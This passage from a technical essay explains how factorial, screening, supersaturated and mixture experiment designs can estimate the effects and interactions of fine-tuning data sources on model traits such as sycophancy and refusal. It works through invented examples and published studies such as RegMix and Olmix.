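Sengupta trained models on 16 of the 32 combinations of the five switches, chosen so that I = GMSEH, with two seeds per combination. Each model had about 51 million active parameters and was trained on 300 million tokens. The defining word has five letters, so the design has resolution V. Each single switch is aliased with the interaction of the other four, and each pair with the interaction of the other three (for example, GM = SEH).

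The table gives the change in prediction error, in nats, for the single switches and the three largest interactions. For the single switches, negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect | Alias | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
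| GM | SEH | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |

The interactions were small but repeatable. Across all ten pairs, the estimates from the two seeds correlated at 0.94, and six of the ten averages were larger than noise could easily explain. The positive interaction of M and H means their benefits partly overlap. If the alias GSE is negligible, M lowers the error by about 0.063 nats without H but only 0.038 with it.

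Testing one change at a time can be misleading. Adding only the gate to the plain model lowered the error by 0.019 nats, about as much as the extra normalization did on average, but the gate's average effect over the 16 combinations was practically zero.

The gate also provides a rough check on the design's main assumption, that interactions of three or more switches are negligible. If they were all zero, the effect of G with the other switches off would equal its main effect minus its four pairwise interactions. For seed 0, the predicted effect is a rise in error of 0.001 nats, but the measured effect is a fall of 0.019. The gap is about four times the typical noise in such a comparison. It depends on a single run of the plain model, but it suggests that some higher-order interactions aren't negligible, so some pairwise estimates may be partly wrong.

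The two seeds can't settle this, as Sengupta acknowledges. With the same 32 runs, the study could have trained all 32 combinations once, which would have given about the same standard error for every effect and no aliasing. The repeats did provide a direct estimate of the noise, but adding a few repeated runs to the full factorial would have done so too.

### Estimating noise without repeats

The repeats were still valuable, because the first noise estimate was badly wrong. With one seed, Sengupta had 16 scores and 16 quantities to estimate, which left nothing over for measuring noise. The usual solution is a method that the statistician Russell Lenth published in 1989. It assumes that most of the effects are really zero, so that their spread reflects only noise. Xampeny, Grima and Tort-Martorell (2017), in *Selecting significant effects in factorial designs*, describe the steps, which are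 easy to follow with Sengupta's results for seed 0:

1. Take the median size of the 15 estimated effects, 0.0094, and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. (For normally distributed noise, 1.5 times the median size is about one standard deviation.)
2. Discard any effect more than 2.5 times as large as this, here E, M and H.
3. Take the median size of the remaining 12 effects, 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5 again. The result, 0.0102, is the estimated standard error of an effect.

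This standard error implies that single runs vary by about 0.020 nats, but the repeated runs varied by only 0.0036. Lenth's estimate was too high because it counted many small but real effects as noise. Only E, M and H stood out with that estimate, while the repeated runs also revealed the effect of S and several of the interactions.

Xampeny and colleagues found a similar problem in a 16-run test of mailed credit card offers. Lenth's method identified three effects. The researchers then estimated the noise from the five interactions of three or more factors, which they assumed to be zero. The threshold for detecting an effect fell from 29.4 orders to 13.5, and they found two more effects, including an interaction between the annual fee and the account-opening fee. In simulations of 16-run experiments, this alternative matched or beat Lenth's method if the experimenter could safely assume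 that at least five effects were zero. An experiment with eight sources in 16 runs has no such group of effects, because each of the seven leftover comparisons contains four two-source interactions.

Lenth's method should do better in the worked example, where 11 of the 15 comparisons for sycophancy are truly zero. But it is conservative with only 15 comparisons. Even if it correctly estimated the standard error as 2 points, its threshold would be 5.1 points, compared with 3.9 when the standard error is known. The chance of detecting A's effect would fall from 98 percent to about 92 percent, and the chance of detecting the main effect of B or D from 52 percent to 28 percent.

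### Are higher-order effects really small?

Fractional designs depend on *effect hierarchy*, the assumption that main effects are usually larger than two-factor interactions, which are usually larger than three-factor interactions. Li (2006) tested this assumption in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, using 46 published full factorial experiments, mostly in engineering, with 113 measured outcomes. Full factorials have no aliasing, so Li could estimate every effect separately.

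| Type of effect | Number tested | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 41% |
| Interactions of two factors | 569 | 11% |
| Interactions of three factors | 383 | 6.8% |
| Interactions of four factors | 141 | 2.8% |

The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-factor interaction. Heredity was even clearer, with two-factor interactions active 33 percent of the time when both factors had active main effects, 4.5 percent when one did, and 0.5 percent when neither did.

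These figures support the general assumption, but higher-order interactions are numerous enough to cause trouble even if each one is unlikely to be active. Eight sources have 56 three-way interactions, and the 16-run design aliases seven of them with each main effect. If data sources behaved like Li's engineering factors, and the interactions were independent, the chance that at least one of those seven was active would be 39 percent. Most would be small, but Li found many interactions larger than the median main effect. Li's percentages may be too high, because the experimenters had probably dropped unimportant factors before running a full factorial. They may also be too low, because Li used Lenth's method to decide which effects were active, and it can miss real ones.

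Changing the scale of measurement can remove some interactions, but not reliably. In one of Li's examples, a 128-run experiment on drag in disengaged clutches, taking logarithms raised the number of active two-factor interactions from 9 to 12.

Woods and Lewis cite evidence from industrial experiments that heredity can fail too. If a source raised sycophancy by 8 points when D was present and lowered it by 8 when D was absent, its main effect would be zero and its interaction with D would be 8. An experimenter who looked only for interactions between sources with large main effects would miss this one.

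For training data, the most worrying exceptions to effect hierarchy are redundant sources and sources that work only together. If any one of *k* sources is enough to raise a trait by *T* points, all main effects and interactions among those sources have the same size, *T*/2^(*k*−1), and differ only in sign. If F and G were joined by a third interchangeable safety collection, the main effects would be 5, the two-way interactions −5 and the three-way interaction 5. If the trait appears only when all *k* sources are present, the effects have the same size but are all positive.

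Even a resolution IV design can fail in these cases. Suppose the three sources in the earlier case, which add 24 points only when all are present, are A, B and D. Their joint interaction is 6, the same as each main effect. The 16-run design sets H = ABD, so H would also appear to have an effect of 6, even if it did nothing. Whenever any three of A, B, D and H are on, the fourth is on too, so the data can't show which three are needed, or whether all four are. One more run, with A, B and D on and H off, would show whether the trait appears without H.

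## Screening many sources and searching for interactions

Sixteen runs are enough for eight sources, but real recipes have more. Olmo 3's chat fine-tuning data come from 22 collections, and a regular resolution IV design for 22 sources takes 64 runs, or about $1.2 million at $18,400 each. A *screening design* costs less because the experimenter makes more assumptions and so needs fewer runs. It is meant only to find the handful of sources that deserve a closer look.

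### Three working assumptions

Twenty-two sources have 22 main effects, 231 two-source interactions and 1,540 three-source interactions. Two dozen runs are too few to estimate them all, so screening relies on three assumptions, each of which was roughly true in Li's engineering data.

*Effect sparsity* means that only a few sources matter. The experimenter can then look for the small set of sources that best explains the scores, instead of estimating every effect. With 22 sources, there are 1,540 possible sets of three. A dozen runs can't provide 22 separate estimates, but they may rule out most of these sets. Woods and Lewis warn that a small screening experiment may miss active factors if there are many of them.

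The other two assumptions, *effect hierarchy* and *effect heredity*, are familiar from fractional designs. Effect hierarchy justifies looking for main effects first, and effect heredity then narrows the search for interactions. If four of the 22 sources have main effects, only six of the 231 possible pairs contain two of those sources, and 78 contain at least one.

### Twelve runs for eleven sources

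The statisticians Plackett and Burman found balanced designs in which the number of runs is a multiple of four but not a power of two. For example, 12 runs can screen up to 11 sources, and 24 runs can screen up to 23. In the worked example, a main effect from the 12-run design has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 5.7 for 12 random subsets.

The disadvantage is that interactions bias the estimated main effects. Woods and Lewis show that in the 12-run design, an interaction between two sources shifts the estimated main effect of every other source by a third of the interaction's size. With 11 sources, this affects nine main effects. In a regular 16-run design for 11 sources, an interaction would shift at most one main effect, but by the interaction's full size.

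For sycophancy, the interaction of B and D is 4 points, which shifts the estimated main effect of every source except B and D by only about 1.3 points, up or down. If sources A to H take the first eight columns of the design that Woods and Lewis print, A appears to add 6.7 points instead of 8. With a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the chance of detecting A's effect falls from 93 percent to 82 percent.

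The problem is worse for refusal, where F and G have an interaction of −10. This shifts the estimated effect of each of the other six sources by 3.3 points, although none of them affects refusal. Each estimate then has a 30 percent chance of passing the threshold instead of 5 percent, and the chance that at least one passes is 88 percent.

The experimenter can correct this because F and G stand out, with estimated effects of about 10 points each. By the heredity principle, their interaction is the first to try, and adding it to the regression explains all six shifts. The 12 runs include each combination of F and G three times, so if no other source affects refusal, they amount to a two-by-two factorial with three repeats. In a regular resolution III design, complete aliasing could make this correction impossible.

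Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025), in *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, simulated 20-run designs for seven factors, in which interactions also partly overlap with other effects. All the analysis methods found most of the active effects when there were two main effects and two interactions, but they missed more when there were four of each. Comparing every small regression and choosing the size that best predicted each run from the other 19 gave the best balance between missing real effects and reporting false ones.

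If 24 more runs are feasible, a fold-over removes the leakage. It adds the mirror image of every run in the 24-run design, for a total of 48 runs for 22 sources, 16 fewer than the regular design of resolution IV.

### Adding a half setting

*Definitive screening designs* give each source a third setting halfway between off and on, which for training data could mean including half of the source's examples. Testing *k* sources takes 2*k* + 1 runs, so eight sources need 17 runs and 22 sources need 45. One run sets every source to half. The others come in pairs, one pair for each source. Both runs in a pair set that source to half, and every other source is on in one run and off in the other.

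Because the runs come in mirrored pairs, interactions between two sources don't affect the estimated main effects. The 16-run resolution IV design also achieves this for eight sources, with a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 2.1. The reason to add a seventeenth run is to test whether a source has a diminishing effect. If half of F raised refusal as much as all of F, the average score with half of F would be 5 points above the midpoint between the averages with none and all of it. Only three runs include half of F, so the standard error of this comparison is about 2.5 points. The design also can't fully separate diminishing effects from interactions. An experimenter who mainly cares about amounts needs a design that varies the shares directly.

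### Fewer runs than sources

A *supersaturated design* has too few runs to estimate even the average and all the main effects. One 12-run design in Woods and Lewis covers 21 sources. It would fit Olmo 3's chat data if the experimenter merged two of the safety collections, and the 12 runs would cost $221,000.

The design starts from the 12-run Plackett–Burman design for 11 sources. It assigns the other ten sources to the columns for the interactions of source 1 with sources 2 through 11. Source 1 overlaps with no other source, but each of the remaining 20 overlaps by one-third with nine others. If one of those 20 raises sycophancy by 8 points, a simple comparison of averages will shift the estimates for the nine it overlaps with by 2.7 points each. Each of the ten added sources is also completely aliased with the interaction whose column it uses.

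Some overlap between sources is unavoidable when they outnumber the runs. The usual criterion, E(*s*²), is to minimize the average squared overlap over all pairs of sources. Under another, Bayesian D-optimality, the experimenter assumes that most effects are close to zero and chooses the runs that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In simulations that Woods and Lewis cite, designs based on the two criteria performed about equally well.

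Ordinary regression has no unique solution with so few runs, so the analysis has to assume that only a few sources have substantial effects. The experimenter can use the LASSO or compare regressions that each include only a few sources. Weese and colleagues tested several such methods on designs with 14 runs and 24 factors, 12 runs and 26 factors, and 18 runs and 22 factors, with three to nine of the factors active.

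All the methods missed more active factors when more factors were active, and they performed worst with 12 runs for 26 factors. The LASSO missed the most active factors when its penalty was chosen by five-fold cross-validation. With leave-one-out cross-validation, it missed the fewest but reported the most false effects. Weese and colleagues recommend either comparing small regressions or using a version of the LASSO that discards small coefficients and refits the rest.

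In their simulations, though, the weakest active main effect was four times the standard deviation of the noise. A's effect on sycophancy is only twice the standard deviation, so real effects of that size would be much easier to miss.

False findings can easily outnumber real ones. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, report that a cross-validated LASSO typically selects about 19 of 80 factors when only five are active, so at least 14 of the 19 are false. They instead discard factors over several rounds, which makes the design adaptive. Woods and Lewis consider a missed factor worse than a false one, because follow-up runs can expose a false finding but won't include a factor that screening missed. Still, a list of 19 factors is of little use to an experimenter who can do only six more runs.

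Even the best design for a given number of factors and runs can be useless. Stallrich, Young and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery*, point out that an "optimal" design exists for 100 factors in two runs. They recommend calculating, before any run, the probability that the LASSO will pick exactly the active factors and get the direction of each effect right. This requires guessing the number of active factors and the size of their effects, much like an ordinary power calculation. If the probability is near zero, the experiment needs a larger budget or fewer sources.

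### Choosing the subsets or drawing them by lot

A design that trains each model on a random subset of sources is also supersaturated if it has fewer runs than sources. Lin and colleagues used such a design to search 5,025 image sources with 739 models.

With 21 sources and 12 runs, choosing the subsets deliberately rather than at random makes a clear difference. In the design above, no two sources overlap by more than one-third. If coin flips decided which sources went into each run, about eight pairs would overlap by two-thirds or more. There would also be a one-in-ten chance that two sources had identical or exactly opposite columns, and no analysis could then separate their effects. Stallrich and colleagues say that random designs generally perform poorly with so few runs.

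The advantage shrinks as the sources outnumber the runs by more. Han and colleagues build their designs around a limit on overlap that Welch published in 1974. It implies that with *N* runs and *k* sources, the average squared overlap can't be less than

(*k* − *N*)/(*k* − 1)

times its expected value in a random design. The fraction is 0.45 for 21 sources in 12 runs, so careful choice could reduce the average squared overlap by up to 55 percent. (The design above achieves 43 percent.) With Lin and colleagues' 5,025 sources and 739 runs, the fraction is 0.85, and no design could have achieved a reduction of more than 15 percent. Coin flips are a reasonable choice at that scale, but not for a few dozen sources.

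When an experimenter deliberately chooses the subsets, the exact criterion matters little unless the directions of the effects are known. Stallrich and colleagues prove that if all the active effects are positive, a small positive overlap between sources is better than none. With 14 runs and 20 factors, designs built using the known directions were much more likely to recover the right factors than a design built without them. An experimenter could reasonably assume that safety collections raise refusal if they have any effect. The direction is harder to guess for sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues' harmless-looking preference data showed.

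### Interactions nobody has named

The designs so far find main effects and leave the experimenter to guess which interactions to add. Another group of methods searches all possible interactions at once, on the assumption that only a few are large. They begin by writing the trait as a sum over groups of sources. In the *Möbius form*, the score of a data version *S* is

score(*S*) = sum of *m*(*T*) over every group *T* contained in *S*

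The formula for sycophancy, 20 + 8*a* + 8*bd*, is already in this form. The empty group has a term of 20, A and the pair BD have terms of 8, and the other 253 terms are zero. The *Fourier form* uses the −1/+1 coding from the worked example and has five nonzero terms for sycophancy.

The experimenter can calculate the other summaries from the Möbius terms, using the rules in *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024). A source's Shapley value is the sum of the terms that include it, each divided by the number of sources in the term. The half-filled average is the same sum, but with each term divided by 2^(*t*−1), where *t* is the number of sources in the term. Under both rules, B gets half of the 8 points in the BD term.

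Kang and colleagues search by removing sources in pools, an idea from group testing. Dorfman proposed group testing in wartime to screen soldiers for syphilis with fewer tests. Their blood samples would be pooled, and one negative result would clear everyone in the pool.

For example, put A and B in one pool and D and E in another, and train on four versions of the data. Without noise, sycophancy would be 36 with all sources, 20 without the first pool, 28 without the second and 20 without either. Differences between these scores sort the Möbius terms by the pools they touch:

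- Terms that involve only the first pool add up to 28 − 20 = 8.
- Terms that involve only the second pool add up to 20 − 20 = 0.
- Terms that involve both pools add up to 36 − 28 − 20 + 20 = 8.

To identify the terms, the experimenter repeats the four runs without A. The first sum falls to zero and the third stays at 8, so A is part of the first term but not the other. The experimenter then removes other sources, several at a time, to identify the rest. If two terms fall into the same sum, a different choice of pools may separate them. The experimenter can also subtract any term already found from the other sums.

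If there are *K* nonzero terms, each involving at most *t* of the *k* sources, the number of runs grows in proportion to *Kt* log *k*. For ten terms of at most two sources each, with 22 sources in total, *Kt* log₂ *k* is about 90. The number of runs is that figure times a constant that the theory does not specify. The experimenter can choose all the runs in advance and train them in parallel.

Noise is the main obstacle to using this method for retraining. In the example, the first sum has a standard error of 5.7 points and the third has one of 8, as large as the effect. Training each of the four versions 16 times would reduce the third sum's error to 2 points. But that takes 64 runs, and a resolution V design with the same number of runs would measure all 28 two-source interactions just as precisely. Kang and colleagues have a version of the algorithm that tolerates noise, but in their practical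 examples they query finished models, such as by hiding words of a film review from a sentiment classifier.

### Finding interactions with decision trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is less exact but simpler to apply. It uses random subsets that include each item with probability one half, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outcomes. Gradient-boosted trees are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits on whether B is included, and then on whether D is included, represents an interaction between B and D without anyone having to specify it. The algorithm converts the trees into Fourier form and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

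Trees work well here because a tree usually finds a large interaction by first splitting on one of its members. They therefore depend on a strict form of hierarchy, in which the smaller groups within a large interaction also have large terms. Butler and colleagues tested this by hiding words or image patches from two trained models. When they removed one member at a time from a large interaction, the smaller group also had a large term more than 80 percent of the time. The trees did badly in a simulation where five-way interactions appeared without any smaller ones.

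Interactions between redundant sources, or between sources that work only together, should be easy for the trees to detect because the main effects are as large as the interactions. Interactions are harder to detect when adding one source reverses another's effect, because there may then be no main effect to guide the trees' first split.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *k* log₂ *k* subsets. Their older method, SPEX, needed about ten times as many for the same accuracy. For 22 sources, that means 196 to 785 runs, or $3.6 million to $14.4 million at Olmo 3's price. For eight sources, it means 48 to 192 of the 256 possible versions, which saves little over training them all. These multiples come from tests with 60 to 512 inputs, so they may be a poor guide for so few sources.

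Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to retraining in one experiment, using the 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had already trained. For 60 test pictures, ProxySPEX identified near-duplicate training images that substituted for one another, and images of different classes that seemed to help the classifier only in combination. Butler and colleagues show the images but did not retrain without them to confirm the interactions.

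### Writing redundancy as a product

Redundancy is awkward for methods that look for a few nonzero terms. If any one of five safety collections raises refusal by 20 points, the Möbius form needs 31 terms besides the constant, all of the same size. Yet one product is enough to describe the whole pattern:

refusal = 25 − 20(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)(1 − *f*₄)(1 − *f*₅)

The product is 1 if all five collections are off and 0 otherwise.

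Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit sums of products to the results of retraining. Each product has one factor per source, which takes one value when the source is on and another when it is off. Both traits in the worked example need only two products, which means 32 numbers for eight sources and 88 for 22, although some are redundant. A second version, the tensor train, arranges the sources in a line and links neighbors through small matrices. It works best when interchangeable sources are adjacent. In both versions, the number of products or the size of the matrices is chosen by testing predictions on runs left out of the fitting.

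One of the paper's tests resembles the worked example. It uses eight groups of training facts, each describing a relation between 11 items. Three groups cover relations A, B and C, a fourth is a copy of A, and the other four are distractors. The test questions require chaining A, B and C, so the learner needs B, C and either copy of A. The learner is a set of small tables of numbers, one for each relation, rather than a language model.

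Heidari and colleagues trained the model on all 256 combinations with each of three seeds, so they knew the true Shapley values and interactions. They then fitted each method to randomly chosen runs and repeated this 20 times per seed. With 32 runs, the sum of products was about as accurate as ordinary regressions with interaction terms. With 64 runs, it had the lowest average error of the methods compared for Shapley values, two-way interactions and three-way interactions.

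This is encouraging, but the test had almost no noise because it compared each seed's estimates with results from the same seed. A real trait score would vary between seeds. The test also used random subsets and did not include a resolution V design, which an experimenter could train instead with 64 runs.

The paper's other experiments used neural networks, and the results vary with the task:

- *Small transformers, 24 groups.* The task had redundancy built in. After 512 runs, an additive regression left 69 percent of the variance between new subsets unexplained, the best conventional method left 39 percent and the sum of products left 15 percent. After 256 runs, the last two figures were 56 and 49 percent.
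- *Small transformers, 12 groups.* The aim was to find the eight sets of three groups that together taught everything a question required, among 220 candidates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the tensor train scored 0.76 after 160 new runs and a cubic regression 0.32. After 64 runs, the regression was slightly ahead, at 0.20 against 0.17.
- *Qwen2-7B, 10 groups.* The researchers fine-tuned this 7-billion-parameter language model 96 times on facts about people's sports and music. The sum of products explained 67 percent of the variance between new subsets, and an additive regression explained 58 percent.
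- *RoBERTa, 8 groups.* This small language model learned to classify news articles. With 128 runs, the typical error in the Shapley values was 33 percent for the tensor train and 36 percent for an additive regression. KernelSHAP, a regression designed only to estimate Shapley values, had an error of 12 percent.

The RoBERTa result is probably the most relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers had not built strong interactions into the task. With other numbers of runs, conventional regressions estimated these values more accurately than either tensor method. Heidari and colleagues also found that recovering interactions better did not always lead to better choices of training data. In the task with 12 groups, a cubic regression chose complete training sets every time, and the tensor train did so 98 percent of the time.

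### Retraining runs and cheap queries

Much of the evidence that unnamed interactions can be found comes from querying already trained models. In one of Butler and colleagues' experiments, each query switched off part of a language model and tested the rest. This took 1.7 seconds on one GPU, so they could collect 5,000 results in about two and a half hours. A single fine-tuning run of Olmo 3's large Think model took 9,216 GPU-hours, about 20 million times as much GPU time as one query. Training results also vary with the random seed, while a repeated query can give the same answer every time.

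| Method | Runs for 22 sources | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Burman | 24 | Physical experiments and simulations |
| Definitive screening | 45 | Physical experiments |
| Chosen supersaturated design | 22 or fewer | Simulated data and computer models |
| Random subsets with the LASSO | No fixed number | Retraining, mostly of image classifiers |
| Sparse Möbius search | About 90 times an unknown constant, for ten terms | Queries to trained models |
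| ProxySPEX | 196 to 785 | Queries, and one reanalysis of retrained image classifiers |
| Tensor networks | No rule; 256 to 1,024 in tests with 24 groups | Retraining, including two pretrained language models |

For 22 sources and a budget of about two dozen runs, the Plackett–Burman design seems the best choice. Its 24 runs would cost $442,000 and estimate each main effect with a standard error of 1.6 points. Even after a Bonferroni correction for 22 tests, it would detect an 8-point effect about 97 percent of the time if no interaction distorted the estimate. The interaction searches need hundreds of runs for 22 sources, so they are practical only if each run is far cheaper.

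## Varying the share of each source

The designs so far switch each source on or off, but developers often need to know how much of a source to use, such as whether safety data should make up 5 or 15 percent of the fine-tuning mixture. On/off designs are poorly suited to this question when the amount of training is fixed, because the shares must sum to one, so each source's share depends on how many others are on.

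Chemists and food scientists have the same problem with recipes. *What is a mixture design?*, in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of stainless steel, whose strength depends on the proportions of iron, copper, nickel and chromium. Statisticians call such studies *mixture experiments* and have developed special regression models and designs for them.

### No source has an effect by itself

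Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a fixed number of examples from three sources: chat logs, forum posts and textbook answers. In this second invented example, a model trained only on chat logs has a sycophancy score of 36, one trained only on forum posts scores 28, and one trained only on textbook answers scores 20. If blending the sources simply averages these scores, then

sycophancy = 36*c* + 28*f* + 20*t*

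where *c*, *f* and *t* are the shares. Raising the share of forum posts by 10 percentage points lowers sycophancy by 0.8 points if they replace chat logs, but raises it by 0.8 if they replace textbook answers. "The effect of forum posts" is undefined until the experimenter says what they replace.

This is a *first-order Scheffé model*, named after the statistician Henry Scheffé, who introduced it in 1958. With *k* sources whose shares are *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, it is

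score = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

Each coefficient is the expected score of a model trained on that source alone. A source that makes no difference therefore has a coefficient close to those of the other sources, not close to zero. Because the shares sum to one, adding 5 to every coefficient has the same effect as adding a constant of 5, so the regression has no separate constant.

The *second-order Scheffé model* adds a term β_ij *x*_i *x*_j for every pair of sources. The coefficient β_ij measures how far a blend of the two departs from averaging. In a half-and-half blend, the product of the shares is ¼, so the score is β_ij/4 above the average of the scores for each source alone. The model doesn't need squared terms because, as Goos, Jones and Syafitri explain in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments*, the square of a share equals the share minus its products with all the other shares.

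Six runs are enough to fit the second-order model to three sources. Suppose the true scores are these:

| Mixture | Sycophancy | Average of the pure scores |
|---|---|---|
| All chat logs | 36 | – |
| All forum posts | 28 | – |
| All textbook answers | 20 | – |
| Half chat logs, half forum posts | 32 | 32 |
| Half chat logs, half textbook answers | 22 | 28 |
| Half forum posts, half textbook answers | 24 | 24 |

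Only the blend of chat logs and textbook answers departs from its average, by −6 points, so its coefficient is 4 × (−6) = −24:

sycophancy = 36*c* + 28*f* + 20*t* − 24*ct*

With equal shares of all three sources, sycophancy is 25.3. Removing the chat logs and splitting their share between the other two lowers it to 24, but removing the forum posts instead lowers it to 22. Cutting the forum posts reduces sycophancy more, even though the chat logs are the most sycophantic source by themselves. Perhaps the model learns from the textbook answers to stand by its facts in conversation.

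NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* describes an experiment in which researchers blended three plastics into yarn and measured how far it stretched. Of the three pure plastics, polypropylene stretched the most, but the fitted equation predicts the most stretch from a blend of about 70 percent polypropylene and 30 percent polyethylene.

Noise is a bigger problem for these interactions than for those in a factorial design, because the product of two shares never exceeds ¼. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the coefficient of −24 has a standard error of almost 20 when estimated from six runs, one per mixture. A 90 percent chance of detecting it would require seven runs on each mixture, or 42 in total.

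### Choosing which mixtures to train

An experimenter can choose mixtures that give precise coefficients or mixtures that give precise predictions. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of terms in the model for mixture *x*. For three sources, these are the three shares and their three products. Write this list as one row of a table *Z* for each run, and let *M* = *Z*′*Z*, which statisticians call the information matrix. The variance of the predicted score for a new mixture is then

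σ² *f*(*x*)′ *M*⁻¹ *f*(*x*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one run.

A *D-optimal* design maximizes the determinant of *M*, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the coefficients. An *I-optimal* design minimizes the prediction variance averaged over all possible mixtures. This average is σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *M*⁻¹*W*, where *W* is the average of *f*(*x*)*f*(*x*)′ over all mixtures. The experimenter can calculate both criteria before any training.

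For three sources and the second-order model, Goos and colleagues found that the six mixtures in the table are the optimal six-run design under both criteria. With a seventh run, the I-optimal design adds the equal blend of all three sources, while a D-optimal design repeats one of the six mixtures. Any of the six can be repeated without affecting D-optimality, but the average prediction variance is 0.62σ² if the repeated mixture is a pure source and 0.55σ² if it is a half-and-half blend, compared with 0.50σ² for the I-optimal design.

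With 30 runs, the D-optimal design assigns five runs to each of the six mixtures. The I-optimal design assigns six to each half-and-half blend, and three each to the pure sources and the equal blend. If σ is 4 points, the typical prediction error is 1.3 points for the I-optimal design and 1.4 for the D-optimal one. The I-optimal design is less accurate for nearly pure mixtures, which a developer is unlikely to use. With more sources, it assigns a larger share of runs to blends of three. For six sources, these blends make up 45 percent of the runs and pure sources 13 percent.

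An I-optimal design therefore suits a developer who wants to predict the traits of an untested recipe. But the second-order model has 36 coefficients for eight sources and 253 for 22, and ordinary regression requires at least one run per coefficient. At $18,400 a run, the experiment would cost at least about $662,000 for eight sources or $4.7 million for 22.

### Reanalyzing 512 small models

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) applied these methods to the published results of RegMix, a method for choosing pretraining data (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). RegMix trains many tiny models on random mixtures, fits a regression to the results and trains a larger model on the mixture with the best predicted result. The data cover 17 domains of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers, legal opinions and emails. Liu, Zheng and colleagues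 drew 512 mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that sum to one, and trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. The outcome was validation loss, the model's error in predicting held-out text.

With 17 domains, the second-order model has 17 single-domain terms and 136 interactions. Adding the interactions as a group improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. Mao and Du then used the LASSO to remove weak terms, which left all 17 single-domain terms and 63 interactions. Of these interactions, 51 lowered the loss and 12 raised it.

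The four largest interactions paired the web text with scientific papers from arXiv (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), legal opinions (−2.31) and computer code (−2.24). These four domains looked unhelpful from their single-domain coefficients and became useful only in combination with web text. In a mixture of 50 percent web text and 10 percent arXiv papers, their interaction lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.1 × 2.62 = 0.13. The emails of the bankrupt company Enron had the lowest single-domain coefficient. Mao and Du warn against reading the coefficients as forecasts for pure domains, so this result doesn't show that a model trained only on Enron emails would be the best.

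To test the equations, the researchers ranked new mixtures by predicted loss and compared this ranking with the ranking by actual loss. The table gives the rank correlations for models of three sizes. LightGBM is a program that fits gradient-boosted decision trees.

| Equation, fitted to the 512 smallest models | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
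| Second-order Scheffé, 80 terms | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

For the billion-parameter models, adding interactions raised the correlation from 0.879 to 0.975, slightly above LightGBM's 0.962. There were only 64 mixtures at this size, and the 95 percent intervals overlap widely (0.949 to 0.985 with interactions and 0.913 to 0.982 for LightGBM). With 256 mixtures at each of the smaller sizes, LightGBM was clearly better. The Scheffé equation's coefficients are easy to interpret, but the equation evidently misses part of the relationship between mixture and loss.

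Mao and Du next asked whether well-chosen mixtures could replace some of the 512 random ones. They could not know in advance whether interactions would matter, so they looked for designs that did well on average under the first-order and second-order models. They simulated training results from the 80-term equation, added noise, refitted the equation and ranked the 64 billion-parameter mixtures. After 1,000 simulations for each design size, they found that about 350 chosen runs ranked the mixtures as well as the 512 original ones. (They also describe the saving as about 25 percent, which would mean 384 runs.)

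The saving is modest, even though random designs had an average prediction variance 12 to 14 times that of the chosen design when each used 512 runs. The random runs already ranked the mixtures well, so the chosen design's extra precision could improve the ranking only slightly.

### Corners of the design

The simulation assumes that the fitted equation is correct, so it can't show how the chosen design would perform if the equation were wrong. This is a serious limitation, since LightGBM's better predictions for small models suggest that the equation is at least partly wrong. Mao and Du acknowledge that thresholds or higher-order interactions could make a second-order model too restrictive.

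The result also may not apply to traits. Loss is averaged over a large amount of text and tends to change smoothly with the mixture, but a rate of refusal or sycophancy can stay near zero and then jump.

The chosen mixtures may be unsuitable for an assistant. Most shares in the design are 0, and the rest are mostly near one-half or 1. Such mixtures are reasonable for measuring loss, but a model fine-tuned only on refusals might refuse everything, and one fine-tuned only on mathematics might be unable to hold the conversation that a sycophancy test requires. Small sources would also have to be repeated, since filling a 400,000-example run from one source of 50,000 examples means using each example eight times.

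One solution is to keep part of the mixture fixed. For example, every run could take 60 percent of its data from a standard assistant mixture and vary only the other 40 percent. The "pure" runs would then contain 60 percent standard data and 40 percent of one source, and the same Scheffé models and designs would apply to the variable part. However, the effects would be smaller. In the three-source example, the 16-point gap between pure chat logs and pure textbook answers would shrink to 6.4 points, assuming neither source interacts with the standard data. The interaction between the two sources in a half-and-half blend would shrink from −6 points to about −1, because it depends on the product of their shares. With 4 points of noise per run, an interaction that small would be practically undetectable, but it would also matter much less to a developer who varies only that 40 percent.

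### How many runs per source

Far fewer runs may be enough if the equation is simpler. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that the Allen Institute for AI used to choose pretraining mixtures for Olmo 3. They predict each test score with a log-linear equation,

score = *c* + exp(*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*x*ₘ)

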